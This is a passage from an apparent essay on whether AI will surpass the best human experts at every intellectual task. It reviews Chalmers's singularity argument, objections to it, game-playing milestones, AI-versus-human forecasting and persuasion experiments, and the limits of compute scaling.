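Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI is that people could copy the brain. Every organ of the body appears to be a machine in the broad sense, a system of parts that interact according to physical laws, and the brain seems to be no exception. Computers can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. So people should eventually be able to emulate a brain, which means simulating it in enough detail to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. The emulation would be about as capable as the owner, so it would be human-level AI. If this is right, human-level AI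 is possible even if nobody ever builds it by emulating a brain.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers allows about a century for simulating brain cells and their connections, another for whatever inner structure of neurons still matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants" estimates. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had suggested that decades might be enough.

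One objection is that the brain is not purely physical. If a nonphysical mind steers the neurons, a copy of the neurons would leave that mind out. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little reason to think that consciousness affects behaviour in a way no machine could reproduce, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected instead that a system could behave just like a person and still have no mind. Even if they are right, a system without a mind would still surpass the best chemists at finding drugs if it found better ones than they did.

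Chalmers also argues from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. But Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Suppose intelligence arises on only one in a trillion suitable planets. Anyone who wonders about it will still live on one of those planets, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Intelligence that evolved separately, as in octopuses, is better evidence. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss whether our existence favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more intelligent beings. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this idea, but he concedes enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

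### Gödel, tacit skill and the body

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines, because whatever formal system a machine follows, a person can see the truth of a statement that the machine cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar view and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can simulate.

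The weak step is the claim that a person can see that Gödel's statement is true. It is true only if the system is consistent, and nobody has a general way to tell whether a system complex enough to match a human mathematician is consistent. Chalmers also points out that Penrose's view doesn't rule out artificial intelligence, because if brains use an unusual quantum process, engineers could build a device that uses it too.

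In another form of the objection, Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a system of a higher computational class, and so can never reach superintelligence. Chalmers answers that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so intelligence can vary widely within one. The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed only Lean's three standard axioms, which suggests that Gödel's limit rarely matters in practice.

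The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected in 1972 that human skill does not consist of following rules. An experienced nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse often can't explain how, so no programmer can write the rule down. This was a good criticism of the AI of his day, much of which consisted of hand-written rules. It applies far less to neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of their connections, without anyone having to state a rule. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus's view is compatible with the brain being a mechanical system of roughly this kind.

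Other critics worry that AI will lack a body or a culture. Chalmers replies that developers could supply both, by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings. This is a reasonable argument that AI could overcome these limits, but not that it will do so soon, because a machine that had to learn nursing on a ward might take years. Once one machine had learned, though, every copy of it would have the skill.

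### A claimed proof that machines can't learn it

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go further in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, where they claim to prove formally that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the computing it takes grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer can solve large cases. If the proof worked, premise 2 would be false for any AI that learns from human data, even though the brain is physical.

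The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation $s$ with what a person did in it, and all of them come from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. She has to find a program $A$ below a certain length that behaves like a human slightly more often than random choice would:

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon$$

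Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the subset that counts as human-like in situation $s$, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue that any method for meeting this very low standard would also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. The problem is to decide, from samples of data, whether some short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance.

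Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Solving the known hard problem requires a method that works on *any* distribution that a computer can efficiently sample, but Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on the distribution of human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people playing chess make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences.

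Guerzhoy illustrates the error by applying the proof to photographs. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about people, so the same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test collection, though in fact they can. It would even show that they can't learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

A report on a talk by van Rooij in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, included the important qualification that the theorem applies "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Real learning systems always have built-in assumptions, which researchers call inductive biases. For instance, image networks have a structure that happens to suit natural images.

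Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that no machine can learn. A person who encrypts messages with a secret random key produces text that no machine could learn to predict, but no human expert can predict it either. Guerzhoy concedes that he has not proved that machines can learn human behaviour. It may be too hard to learn, and nobody may ever find a suitable inductive bias.

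Even a sound proof of this kind would not rule out general superiority, because it would cover only machines that learn to behave like people from records of what people do. A machine can surpass people without imitating them. For example, the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 learned Go only by playing against itself.

### Is there a ceiling at the human level?

Machines that can match the best humans at a task will surpass them unless the best humans are already at the limit of what is possible. Chalmers would find it surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit on intelligence. Drew McDermott, one of his critics, accepts that it would be a strange coincidence if the lowest level of intelligence that can sustain a civilisation were also the highest possible.

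Brains also have physical limits that computers don't share:

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest signals | About 120 metres per second | About 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre |
| Switching rate | Usually at most a few hundred times per second | Billions of times per second |
| Size and power | About 1.4 kilograms and 20 watts, inside a skull | A large data centre can draw over 100 megawatts |
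| Items held in mind at once | About four | As many as the memory chips can store |
| Producing another expert | Over 20 years of upbringing and training | The time it takes to copy a file |

A nerve signal crosses a 15-centimetre brain in a little over a thousandth of a second. Light in a fibre travels 250 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does. Copying may be an even bigger advantage than speed. A terabyte of data passes through a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, so a company that had trained one excellent AI to advise surgeons could have a second one the same morning.

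These figures show that the constraints that kept human brains small and slow do not apply to machines, but they don't show that machines will be more intelligent. Neurons are slow, but they work in parallel through something like 100 trillion connections. Size doesn't help without the right organisation either. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours and have not developed science.

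Speed alone could still make a machine superior. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It might be no cleverer than they were at any single step, but it would outperform them at any task that depended on thinking rather than on building and testing.

Measuring skill against human performance can be misleading. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player of all time, yet programs that play much better are not particularly hard to write. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) concludes that he is good at chess only by comparison with other humans.

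### What happened in draughts, chess and Go

Board games offer the longest records of machines going from beginner to better than anybody. The research project AI Impacts (2020) put dates on the stages:

| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best humans, or above | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 at the latest | 2006 | About 49 years |
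| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |

These dates are approximate. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove it was the better player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore uses 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human at the time, was rated 2851. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts this as the superhuman date, although the draws only show that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley.

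The evidence for Go is a little more indirect. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and the October version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) reasons that if the May version could win just over 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half.

The time AI takes to surpass the best humans is shorter when counted from the level of a decent amateur rather than a beginner. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks the leading chess programs from 1984, when the best had a rating of 1631, slightly above an average player's 1500. By 2005, 21 years later, a program had passed the best human players. In draughts, Arthur Samuel's program beat a strong local player in 1962, 32 years before Chinook's match with Tinsley.

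The chess ratings also allow a direct test of whether progress slows at the human level. From 1957 to 2006 the best program gained about 43 points a year. From 2006 to 2020, when the best program reached 3558, the gain was about 47 points a year. The early ratings are doubtful, but nothing suggests that the human level was an obstacle. Chess ratings translate into expected scores. A player who is $d$ points ahead should score

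$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The best program of 2020 was 676 points above the highest rating any human has reached, so it should score about 98%. This is only approximate, because programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs.

Draughts is different because researchers proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. No program can therefore beat a human who makes no mistakes, and Tinsley made almost none. Premise 3 fails for any relevant task that people already do perfectly.

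These games are doubtful evidence about medicine or diplomacy. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on Chinook, told Discover's *the next jump in artificial intelligence* that he had always worked with games because their rules are easy and they are fun. Researchers chose these cases partly because they were easy, so they are not a fair sample of intellectual work. Even a fair sample of three would be weak evidence, because machines that could surpass people at only 70% of all tasks would still win at all three randomly chosen ones about a third of the time.

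Evidence from outside board games is more varied. AI Impacts found that AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, but only three years to go from untrained to trained human level at classifying ImageNet pictures. AI scores on the research mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. Research mathematics is not a game, but, as in games, a machine can check the answers, which is an advantage. These cases are good evidence that the human level doesn't stop machines that are already improving steadily at a task, but much weaker evidence that machines will start improving steadily at every task.

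### Does it matter if humans are specialists?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this argument, saying that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

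The case for general superiority does not depend on which side is right about this. If human abilities are a narrow product of evolution, they are even less likely to mark the limit of what is possible. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as the goal of the field, and define it as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Such an AI would be very close to general superiority.

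They do reject the idea that one system could be best at everything. They rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than every other across all possible problems. They add that a system with limited energy has less of it for each task as the number of tasks grows, so a machine that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably do worse than a specialist at each.

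The theorem covers all possible problems, including data with no pattern. The problems people care about are a small and highly structured subset, and Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular computable problem. Training on several tasks can help when they share structure and hurt when they compete for a model's capacity, so a specialized model may well remain better at some tasks. That would not prevent AI from surpassing experts at every task, since different systems could do different tasks.

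Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that errors accumulate in current language models, which produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance $e$ of going wrong and no mistake is corrected, the chance that $n$ pieces are all correct is $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. If Claude had made an uncorrected mistake in one of every million lines it wrote, the chance of getting 17 million lines right would have been about one in 24 million, yet the Riemann proof passed. The formula doesn't apply when a system can find and repair its mistakes, which is easy with a proof checker and much harder in a long negotiation.

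### Machines that design better machines

If general superiority is possible, one reason to expect people to reach it is competition, since a better program soon replaces almost any program that people find useful. Chalmers turns this into an argument for the step from AI to AI+ that relies on *extendible* methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He notes that human reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't either, because a perfect emulation of a person is only as intelligent as that person. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and today's leading systems all come from machine learning.

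Good gave a more dramatic reason in 1965. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But his argument starts with a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it doesn't show that anybody will build one.

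A modified version avoids this problem. The first machine need not be good at everything as long as it is better than people at building AI. Chalmers formulates this without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. Let $G$ be a measure of the ability to build AI systems. Suppose that people can build a system that exceeds them at this by a factor $\delta > 1$, and that any increase in $G$ brings at least a proportionate increase in the $G$ of the best system one can build. After $n$ generations,

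$$G_n \ge \delta^n G_0$$

where $G_0$ is the human level. If each generation is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations.

Chalmers calls the assumption of proportionate increases the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in this part of the argument. It could be false. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. He replies that a small difference in ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, often leads to a large difference in what people design. This is an analogy rather than a measurement, and Chalmers was disappointed that none of his commentators examined the thesis closely.

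A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody in which we train a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a form of teaching, the superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. No such explosion has happened. Chalmers suggests that pupils' brains limit what teaching can achieve, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. Unlike teachers, who have to work with the brains their pupils have, AI designers can at least change the system they are improving.

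General superiority requires much less than an intelligence explosion. A process that stalled 21% above the best human AI researchers would never produce AI++, but its systems might still surpass every expert. General superiority does require skill at building AI to carry over to every relevant task. Chalmers doesn't require the AI builder to be good at the other task, since a machine with no talent for diplomacy could still build an excellent diplomat. But it would need some way to tell good diplomacy from bad, and nobody knows whether a machine could judge performance at every task.

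### What could still get in the way

Chalmers divides the possible obstacles into structural ones, correlation obstacles and defeaters, and he divides defeaters again into situational and motivational ones:

| Obstacle | What would happen | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, or can't build anything cleverer than themselves, or each gain is smaller than the last | Shrinking gains are the most serious of these |
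| Correlation | Skill at building AI fails to bring other important skills | An open question, but enough skills probably come along |
| Situational defeater | A disaster occurs, or energy or money runs short | Can't rule out disasters, but resources will probably last for many generations of AI+ |
| Motivational defeater | People don't want to build such systems, or somebody prevents it | The likeliest defeaters |

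He does not count everything that could prevent AI++ as a defeater, because then his claim would be "there will be AI++ unless something prevents it", which is almost trivially true. His argument would be wrong if humans turned out to be near the upper limit of intelligence, but it could still be right if a nuclear war destroyed the chip factories. Prinz (2013) observes that the probability of AI++ therefore depends on the probability of defeaters, which the argument leaves open.

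Chalmers thought motivational defeaters, such as people deciding not to build such systems, were more likely to prevent general superiority than situational ones, such as a war. The claim that only a dislocating event could prevent it is therefore stronger than his. He doubted, however, that active prevention would work indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

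## Are there tasks at which the best humans cannot be beaten?

AI can surpass the best human experts at every relevant task only if it is possible to do better than them at each one. In draughts, two perfect players always draw, so a human who played perfectly could not be beaten. Hardly any relevant task is as clearly defined as draughts, but experts may also be close to the limit at messier tasks where luck decides much of the outcome. There might also be tasks at which no AI could surpass experts, however capable it was, because only a particular person can perform them or because nobody agrees on what counts as doing them well.

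### How much room luck leaves

Forecasting is the clearest case. Forecasters often grade yes-or-no predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

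The last term comes from the forecaster's own mistake, which skill can remove. The term $p(1-p)$ is irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible predictor because the outcome is partly random or unknowable. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and an expert who says 60% expects 0.22. So unlimited intelligence would improve the expert's expected score by less than 5%, and in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen, the expert would score better than the perfect forecaster.

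Chess leaves far more room to beat the best humans. By the rating formula given earlier, a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of about 0.99 per game, so the weaker player scores roughly one point in a hundred games.

But the "true probability" of an event depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose certain elections all look like 70% chances to anyone who reads the polls. A forecaster who also reads every local newspaper might sort them into two equally common groups, with chances of 95% and 45%. The average is still 70%, but the best achievable score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, so some of what looked like luck could have been predicted with more research. Nobody can observe the real floor directly, because each election happens only once. We know only that it is no higher than the lowest score anyone has achieved.

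### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that games give people the wrong idea about superhuman machines. Computers easily beat people at chess because they calculate quickly, but few real tasks depend on fast calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many other areas, a lot of error is unavoidable and people already perform close to the best possible level.

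"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The prediction applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't settled how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as limited patience or probabilities that are systematically too high or too low.

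The word "meaningfully" limits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. They could still be right if an AI were slightly but reliably better than every human forecaster, although that would count towards general superiority.

In a 2026 keynote published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan compares such tasks to predicting the weather. No intelligence could say exactly what the weather will be in a year, because the atmosphere is chaotic and tiny errors grow. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random after about 15 days. Weather is a good example of a limit, but it doesn't show that people are close to one, because meteorologists depend on computers to simulate the atmosphere. No expert could forecast anywhere near 15 days ahead with pencil and paper.

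### Bots against professional forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. There were hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. According to Hindustan Times, a Texan named Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours.

This is a weak test of the prediction. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and did not compete as a team. Many questions had little to do with geopolitics, such as whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The scoring also rewarded whoever was closest to the truth for longest, which probably favors a program that can revise its forecasts day and night.

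Metaculus ran a closer test between January and April 2026. It pooled the forecasts of ten professional forecasters and, separately, those of ten leading bots, then compared the two teams on 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. The bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the humans did better. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

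So trained humans in a team were not beaten, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, although these questions also ranged well beyond geopolitics. The trend is less favorable to their prediction. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, lists four earlier contests of this kind, which the bots lost by 8.9 to 20 points. The 20-point loss was the most recent, in the second quarter of 2025. The near-tie could mean that both teams had reached the floor, or that the bots were about to overtake the humans. The prediction would gain support if the scores stayed near zero in future rounds while the underlying models kept improving.

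A small lead could also go unnoticed for a long time. In the example of the 70% event, the perfect forecaster would need to answer about 320 independent questions of that kind before its expected lead over the expert matched the usual margin of error. The professionals and the bots had only 99 questions in common.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides similar evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that the institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning the two are statistically indistinguishable. As of October 2025, the leading model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments (lower is better). The gap showed that the model had not yet reached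 the lowest achievable score, and nothing shows that superforecasters have reached it either.

There is some reason to think the best human forecasters have not reached the limit of what can be predicted. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's program interpreted Amharic election results published by Ethiopia's election board, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI can do a week of its author's research in half an hour. Such research might let a forecaster predict events that otherwise seem to be luck. Betting offers a further hint, since nobody should be able to beat a market consistently if its prices already reflect everything knowable. One Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, though a market with many traders will produce a few spectacular winners by luck.

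AI forecasters still seem to do worse than people on some questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes tests from about a year earlier in which AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic also thinks human judgement is still better for forecasts over periods of years, though AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. Neither weakness is an example of irreducible error, because if people do better than AI at a task, better performance must be possible.

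### Debate champions and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is much less favourable to humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

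| Human persuaders | Their advantages | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | A small bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best of 1,154 in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

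The debaters included four world champions, but the most persuasive person in the first two experiments was still an estimated 4 points behind the AI average. Hackenburg and colleagues then invited 43 debaters back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching improved their results by only about one point, which could be chance.

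The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited its messages to about the same length and speed as the debaters'. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points, and the number of factual claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

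This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Per word, the AI argued no better than the best humans, as one would expect if humans are near the limit of what a short message can do. But the result also counts against their claim that speed is irrelevant in most areas, because speed seems to account for the AI's whole advantage here. A simple tool might close part of the gap, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting and did not let people type while they waited for a reply. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs could have answered much faster.

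In the remaining experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

None of this refutes the prediction as worded. Changing one's opinion of a policy requires no sacrifice. Donating does, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The objection is fair, but it makes the prediction very hard to test. No ethics committee would let researchers persuade people to give up their savings, and nobody runs controlled comparisons between AI and the best human fraudsters.

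Ordinary persuasion matters more for general superiority. Campaigners, fundraisers and diplomats mostly try to convince people of things they might have good reason to accept. The experiments show that AI already does this better than several kinds of expert, at least by text and with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test experienced negotiators or politicians, or anyone speaking face to face.

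If persuasion has a ceiling, it may be in how long the effect lasts. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by only 1.5 points. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations from either.

### Tasks that only a particular person can do

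Consent to an operation normally has to come from the patient. An AI might understand the risks far better than she does and advise her better than any doctor, but its agreement wouldn't be her consent, and neither would the world's best surgeon's. So consent isn't a task at which human experts beat machines, because expertise doesn't qualify anyone to give it for her.

Holding office and bearing witness are harder to classify. A judge's ruling binds people because the law gave that judge authority. A witness's testimony matters because she was there, and because a court can question her and punish her if she lies. Both tasks involve thinking and communicating, and both matter to government, so they literally fit the definition of relevant intellectual tasks. But counting them would make general superiority impossible for a reason unrelated to intelligence.

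It makes more sense to separate the skill in these tasks from the standing of the person who performs them. A judge's skill lies in finding the relevant law, weighing the evidence and giving sound reasons. Other lawyers could compare two draft rulings on these points without knowing who wrote them. The judge's standing turns one of the drafts into a verdict. Only the skill belongs in a comparison between AI and experts. A rough way to separate the two is to ask what would change if everyone learned afterwards that a machine had done the work. A correct proof would still be correct. A verdict might be void, but its reasoning would be just as good.

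Standing can also change. Legislatures already allow companies to own property and sign contracts, and they could allow AI systems to hold certain offices. Whether they would depends on why people want a human in the role. People who want human judges because humans explain their decisions more clearly should change their minds once a machine explains them better, but no improvement in the machine gives a reason to change to those who believe that a person facing prison is owed the judgement of another person.

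Comforting people is a harder case. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. An AI might do well with a dying patient who wants somebody to understand what she is going through. But if she wants somebody who actually feels for her, ratings can't show whether an AI can provide that, because it depends on whether the AI feels anything.

For similar reasons, people could keep much of their work even if AI surpassed them at everything. Chess programs have been better than every human for about twenty years, but people still pay to watch humans play. People might also keep some jobs, though perhaps at very low wages, because machines would be more valuable in others. Similarly, a lawyer who types faster than any assistant may still hire one, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing.

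### When nobody agrees on what counts as better

Moral judgement, literary merit and research taste (a sense for which questions are worth years of work) have no agreed standard of success. In these areas, it is easy to confuse the claim that AI is no better than the best humans with the claim that nobody has shown it to be better.

Suppose an AI writes slightly better novels than the best living novelists, so that good judges who don't know the author prefer its book 55% of the time. It would take about 385 independent comparisons for the expected lead to match the usual margin of error. Each comparison involves two novels, so expert critics would have to do about 770 readings. Probably nobody would ever organise this, so the AI would be the better novelist without anyone having demonstrated it.

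Research taste can at least be judged in hindsight. One could ask an AI and a group of leading scientists which projects to fund, then check fifteen years later which choices succeeded. Even this test would be messy, because funding a project makes it more likely to succeed.

In his keynote for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan calls creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task." He expects AI to lag behind humans at it, partly because AI improves more slowly where nobody can check the answers, though he describes his explanations as hypotheses that still need evidence. He may be right, but he also says that there are no clear tests of creativity even for humans, which makes it hard to establish that AI lags.

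The persuasion experiments give a reason not to rely on people to judge the results. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The participants were not experts, and experts might be harder to fool. Still, if a panel of philosophers came to prefer an AI's moral advice to that of their colleagues, it would be hard to tell whether the advice was wiser or only more convincing.

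Some parts of these tasks do have standards. People can check whether a moral adviser knows the facts, treats similar cases alike and foresees the consequences of its advice. An AI that beat the best humans on all three would have a reasonable claim to be the better adviser, though not a conclusive one, since it could still care about the wrong things.

There may also be no fact about which moral judgements are better. In that case there are no best human experts for AI to surpass, so moral judgement falls outside the comparison and doesn't count as a human victory. If there is such a fact, people probably have plenty of room for improvement, since two careful philosophers who reach opposite conclusions about euthanasia can't both be right.

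## Could progress stall without an outside shock?

Even if AI could in principle surpass people at every relevant task, progress might stall before it does, without a war or a ban. The next improvement might cost more than anyone will pay, or current methods might be unable to teach some skill that experts have. If the stall were permanent, it would disprove the claim that only a dislocating event could prevent general superiority, but a ten-year stall would only delay that superiority.

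AI progress has stalled temporarily before. Research funding shrank in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, both times largely because AI had disappointed its funders. The field recovered from both "AI winters", but two recoveries are only weak evidence that it would recover from another.

### Where the gains come from

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and software adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the software adjusts those numbers to make the approaches that scored well more likely. Both stages use computing power (compute) and data. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute and data.

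Adding compute works reliably, but the returns fall steeply. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a model's loss $L$, a measure of how badly it predicts text, depends on the compute $C$ roughly as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much compute cuts a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Toby Ord finds this paradoxical because AI's abilities have improved quickly despite seemingly poor returns. Part of the explanation is that companies have repeatedly multiplied their compute. Another part is that small reductions in loss have often come with large gains in practical ability. This is also why nobody can use the relationship between compute and loss to calculate how much compute AI would need to surpass a good lawyer.

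Better algorithms make each unit of compute go further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the compute required to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. They also collected estimates of how fast the main inputs have been growing:

| Input | Estimated growth per year | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
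| AI chips | About 3.3 times | Factories, electricity and money |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2–3 times | The supply of good researchers |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times in pretraining, 3.5 to 10 times overall | Harder ideas and scarce compute for experiments |

Estimates of algorithmic progress are the least certain. One analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite finds progress of only 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. If that is right, some algorithmic progress only helps at large scale, so it could slow if models stopped getting bigger.

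### Why the inputs can't keep growing like this

Chips improve, so each dollar buys more computing every year. If the improvement is 40% a year, spending has to grow about 2.4 times a year for total computing power to grow 3.3 times a year. If companies spent $700 billion in the first year, their annual spending would reach roughly $120 trillion, the size of the whole world economy, about six years later. Investors would stop funding this growth long before then.

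Electricity poses the same problem. If computing per watt also improves by 40% a year, a company that starts with a one-gigawatt data centre needs a hundred gigawatts a little over five years later, about a fifth of average US electricity use. AI chip production has grown quickly, partly because manufacturers could switch advanced production lines from phone chips to AI chips, which they can do only once. After that, making more chips requires more factories, which take years to build.

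Data may be a tighter limit for pretraining. Developers commonly increase the size of a model and the amount of text in the same proportion, so the text grows with the square root of compute. At 3.3 times as much compute a year, they would want about 20 times as much text after five years, and the supply of human writing grows far more slowly than that. But developers can generate artificial text, and reinforcement learning needs tasks rather than more human writing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress in algorithms lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage of text may never slow AI much.

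### What would happen if spending stopped growing

A sudden financial crash would be an outside shock, but spending could also level off simply because investors expect the next model not to earn back its cost. To see how much this would slow progress, suppose that progress depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and that each tenfold increase in this product brings the same gain in ability. With compute growing 3.3 times a year and algorithms 3 times, the product grows about tenfold. If spending levelled off, compute would grow only 1.4 times a year because of better chips. The new rate of progress as a share of the old one would be

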